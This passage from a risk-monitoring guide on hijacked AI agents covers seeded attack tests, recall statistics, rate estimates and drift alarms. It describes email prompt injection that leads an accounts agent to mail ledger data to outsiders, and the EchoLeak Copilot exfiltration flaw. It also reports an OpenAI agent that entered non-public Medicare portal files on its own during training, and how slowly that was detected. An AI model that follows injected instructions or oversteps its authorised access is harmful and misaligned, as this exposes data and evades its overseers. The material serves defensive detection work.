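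2. Neutralise the payload. The tester adds a fake supplier with invented bank details to the ledger and sets up a mailbox that the company owns but has not listed among its contacts.
3. Record the test's identifier and start time in a file that the agent and the detection rules can't read. If the rules could recognise a test, they might treat it differently from a real attack.
4. Start an ordinary session and send the tool calls in the model's place, asking for the fake record and then mailing it to the test mailbox. The calls go through the real gateway, enforcement point and mail server.
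5. Note whether an alert came, when it came, and when an analyst read it.
6. Remove the fake supplier and any notes that the agent saved, and mark the session so that nobody counts it as a real hijack.

Hostile emails are the right test for the filter, but they so rarely lead to a hijack that they would seldom test the signals behind it. The tester therefore takes the model's place, as in the test of the outbound rule.

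The outbound rule may also block the message before it reaches the mail server. An alert on the blocked call is useful, but it doesn't test the mail server's records. For some tests, the company should therefore exempt the test mailbox from the rule for a few minutes. The company owns that mailbox, so even a mistake would not send data to a stranger.

A successful test can disrupt real work. Under the register, the analyst must suspend the mail tool after one confirmed message, and doing so during a test would leave real suppliers without replies. Someone who knows about the test should be available to stop the analyst from suspending the tool, but should not step in earlier, because the test also checks whether the analyst reads the alert.

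If no alert comes, the tester follows the test's records along their route, checking whether the mail server logged the message, whether the central log received the record and read its fields, whether the rule matched, and where the alert went. The first step that failed is the one to repair.

### How much 30 tests can establish

Suppose the company runs 30 seeded attacks and 27 raise an alert within the hour. The measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 98%. A true recall of 74% would produce 27 or more alerts only about 3% of the time, and a true recall of 98% would produce 27 or fewer about 2% of the time. With 270 alerts from 300 tests, the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%.

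The range assumes 30 independent tests, so rewordings of one technique don't count separately. The misses may also have something in common. Suppose the tester put the data in the email body in 24 tests and in an attachment in six, and all three misses were attachments. The signal then caught all the data in email bodies but only three of the six attachments, and six tests are too few to estimate recall for attachments precisely (the 95% range is about 12% to 88%). The company should fix the attachment problem and test again, rather than record a recall of 90%.

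Even with a varied set of tests, 90% recall is probably optimistic for skilled attackers. Varied tests are also a poor way to notice a dead sensor, because at 90% recall a working sensor misses one test in ten. If the company ran one test a day, an alarm that waits for two misses in a row would go off by chance about once every 110 days. It is better to run one easy test every day that the signal should always catch, and to investigate the first miss. The harder and more varied tests can run weekly to measure recall.

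### Revising the estimate with live counts

Once the company knows the recall, it can use what happens in normal operation to revise its estimate of 0.24 hijacks a year. The estimate needs a weight, which expresses how much observation it is worth. Suppose the company treats it as one year of observation in which 0.24 hijacks occurred. (A fraction of a hijack is impossible in any real year, but the arithmetic allows it.) In words, the revised estimate is

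(earlier hijacks + detected hijacks) ÷ (earlier years + recall × years of monitoring)

Statisticians call this the gamma-Poisson model, because it describes the uncertain rate with a gamma distribution and the number of events at that rate with a Poisson distribution. If a is the earlier number of hijacks, b the earlier years, n the number detected, r the recall and t the years of monitoring, the new mean is

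(a + n) ÷ (b + rt)

Multiplying the monitoring time t by the recall r gives the company less credit for monitoring that misses some hijacks. Six months at 90% recall count as 0.45 years, so six months without a detected hijack lower the estimate to 0.24 ÷ 1.45, or 0.17. A sensor that has stopped working has a recall of zero, so the estimate doesn't change.

| Six months of monitoring | Detected hijacks | Effective years | Revised estimate per year |
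|---|---|---|---|
| Signal working, no alert | 0 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Signal working, one confirmed hijack | 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Signal dead for three months, no alert | 0 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Signal dead throughout, no alert | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

A single detection changes the estimate far more than six months without one, because the company expected only about 0.1 detections in that time. The estimate is still rough after one detection, with the model's 90% range at about 0.07 to 2.4 hijacks a year.

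The weight of the earlier estimate matters more than the exact recall. If the true recall is 74% or 98% instead of 90%, six quiet months give an estimate of 0.18 or 0.16. But if the company had given its earlier estimate the weight of five years, the quiet months would lower it only to 0.22, and one detection would raise it only to 0.40. This estimate is built largely from guesses, so it should have a small weight. The company should choose the weight before it sees any results, because the owner may otherwise be tempted to pick a large one after bad news.

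The count has to use the same unit as the estimate. The estimate of 0.24 is in campaigns that hijack the agent, so three hijacked sessions from one attacker count as one, and seeded attacks don't count.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, although attackers and software change. One remedy is to give old evidence less weight without changing the current estimate. After changing models, the company could count its earlier year as half a year with 0.12 hijacks. The estimate would still be 0.24 hijacks a year, but a detection in the next six months would raise it to 1.18 instead of 0.86.

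When the company discovers that a signal had stopped working, it may be able to recover some of the lost evidence. An analyst can run the detection rule on the gateway's and mail server's own logs and count the months they cover as monitored, but only if those logs were kept.

### Noticing that a rate has changed

Hijacks are too rare to reveal a trend, but refused tool calls, filter blocks and unparsed records are common enough that a change in their numbers can reveal a problem months before a theft does.

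A limit on the daily count is the simplest test, but it tends to miss small, lasting changes. The accounts agent's enforcement point refuses about 12 legitimate calls a day (again an invented figure). If ordinary variation follows a Poisson distribution, a limit of 25 a day would raise a false alarm about once every four years. But if the average rose to 18, the alarm would take about 15 days to go off.

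The cumulative-sum method, which factories have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, adds up small differences from day to day. If x is today's count, k a reference value and S the running total, the new total is

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

To detect a rise from 12 to 18, the company can set k halfway between them, at 15, and raise an alarm when S exceeds 15. On most normal days the count is below 15, so the total soon returns to zero. After a lasting rise, it grows by about three a day:

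| Day | Refused calls | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 5 |
| 3 | 17 | 7 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 |
| 6 | 21 | 21 (alarm) |

None of these days comes near 25. The method takes about six days on average to detect this change and should still raise a false alarm less than once a year.

A second total, which adds k − x instead, can be used to detect a fall. For a drop from 12 to 6, k should be about 9. This helps when half the records from a sensor go missing, because a check for a zero count would miss the loss. If the agent's workload varies, the company should first adjust for the number of sessions. Otherwise, refusals would appear to rise at the end of every month, when suppliers send more mail.

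An alarm shows only that the rate has changed, and an analyst still has to look for the cause in the traces.

### Changes that require a new test

Some changes make old test results unreliable straight away, so the company shouldn't wait for a count to drift.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The hijack rate, and the detectors' false-alarm rates | Campaigns of 15 attempts, and a sample of ordinary mail |
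| New tool or wider permissions | The list of possible harmful effects | A seeded attack through the new tool, with a new row in the register |
| New prompt | The model's resistance, and the tool calls expected for each task | The saved set of attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New published attack | The assumption that existing controls and signals cover known techniques | A harmless version of the attack, and a search of old logs |
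| New detection rule or log format | The measured recall | The easy seeded test on the same day, then the varied set |

OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging new model versions, rollbacks, prompt updates and changes to safeguards, and notes that these events can themselves be signs of an attack or a mistake. If a prompt changes and nobody on the team changed it, the first step is to investigate, before retesting.

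Each test record should include the input, the output, the model version and its settings. A model can give different answers to the same input, so a saved answer alone is of little use for comparing two versions.

A supplier may change a hosted model without telling its customers. Running a small fixed set of tests every week can catch some of these changes. The company can't run its whole test set after every minor update, but it can mark the old result as out of date and reduce its weight, as in the calculation above.

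### How long detection took in two cases

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies had already deployed. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot disclose internal data without anyone clicking a link. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public advisory appeared on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

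For at least three months, Microsoft knew that several of Copilot's controls could fail together, while its customers had no reason to change their risk estimates. Publishing earlier might have helped attackers. But a customer who read the advisory on 11 June and had kept only 90 days of logs could search back only to mid-March.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The target was a real product, but the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. According to Matsuoka, Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Again, the lack of reported attacks is informative only if Microsoft was likely to notice one, and the published timeline doesn't show how likely that was. Severity scores don't resolve the uncertainty either, since Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

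The 2026 Medicare case has a better record of delays, but it was not an attack by an outsider. An OpenAI agent took unauthorised action by itself during what OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes as internal training and evaluation. The agent was researching public spending on medicines and gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The case can't show how often outsiders hijack agents, but it does show how long an agent's harmful action can go unnoticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament:

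| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare access to 11 August, a day before the latest date in the documents. The discovery came from a review of old training and evaluation runs rather than an alarm. OpenAI had started the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Evidence of the Medicare access had been in OpenAI's records for almost eight weeks, and the review had to cover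 billions of runs to find it.

The portal's owner didn't detect the access in June either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

More than a third of the 88 days passed after OpenAI knew. Its email went to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day, and waited there almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. A seeded-attack test would miss these delays if it stopped timing when the rule fired. It should measure the time until the person with authority to act has the information.

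The first account of the damage also needed revision. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's statement later that month listed credentials among the items the model retrieved. Both accounts say the model did not access patients' records. Waiting for a complete account may delay a warning too long, but a company that warns people earlier should label its first account as provisional.

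OpenAI has since added live monitoring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in an unintended way. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he claimed this let OpenAI alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement on 83 days, but it is one case, described by the company itself, and KBC's report doesn't make clear when the 48 hours began.

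At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. How reassuring this is depends on the search's recall, which Anthropic could measure by adding invented breaches to a copy of the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Reviews like these also depend on how long a company keeps its records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was extending its review back to November 2025, 11 months before the hearing. OWASP recommends placing a hold on relevant logs during an investigation, so that routine deletion doesn't destroy the evidence.

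### What to do at the trigger value

A revised estimate is useful only if it can change how the agent runs. The company should choose the values that trigger action in advance, while no one is under pressure to keep the service open. For the hypothetical accounts agent, they might be:

| Trigger | Immediate action | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| A health check fails for an hour | Hold mail to new recipients and repair the sensor | The easy seeded attack raises an alert |
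| The running total of refusals exceeds 15 | An analyst looks for the cause within a day | The analyst has found and recorded the cause |
| The estimate exceeds 0.5 hijacks a year | Limit each session to the ledger records of the supplier who wrote | New campaign tests bring the estimate below 0.5 |
| One confirmed theft | Suspend the mail tool and revoke the agent's credentials | The owner approves a restart after a fix and a retest |

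OWASP advises enforcing restrictions on an agent in the infrastructure, so that they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Prompting a hijacked agent to stop sending mail may have no effect, but revoking its mail credential will stop it from using that tool. The owner should also be able to restrict a single session or workflow, because shutting down the whole service for a minor alert may cause more harm than the attack.

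Tighter permissions can give detection more time. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 requests, which takes about a week at one request a minute. That delay may bring the risk below the accepted level if someone is watching. If the accounts agent accepted only one email a day from each unknown sender, a campaign of 15 attempts from one address would take at least 15 days. These limits don't help against an attack that works on the first attempt.

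One confirmed hijack would raise the estimate to 0.86 hijacks a year. If the outbound rule fails in half of all hijacks, the expected loss rises from $60,000 to about $214,000 a year. The owner can tighten the agent's permissions, suspend it or formally accept the risk. Acceptance may be reasonable if interrupting the service would cost more, or if the company needs a month to install a better control.

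A formal acceptance of residual risk should be a signed entry in the risk register that gives the estimate and its range, the evidence behind it, the reason for not reducing the risk further, and an expiry date. It should also lapse when its basis changes. If the owner accepted 0.24 hijacks a year for the current model, that acceptance does not cover a new model or an estimate of 0.86. If the failure signal has stopped working, the owner has to decide whether to accept the higher loss expected without it.

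After the one detection, the company would need about four more years without another, at 90% recall, before the formula gave an estimate of 0.24 again. A fix can justify lowering the estimate sooner, because the hijack happened before the system was changed. But almost every incident has a cause that someone can claim to have fixed, so the company should do so only after new attacks, including variations on the one that worked, have failed against the repaired agent.
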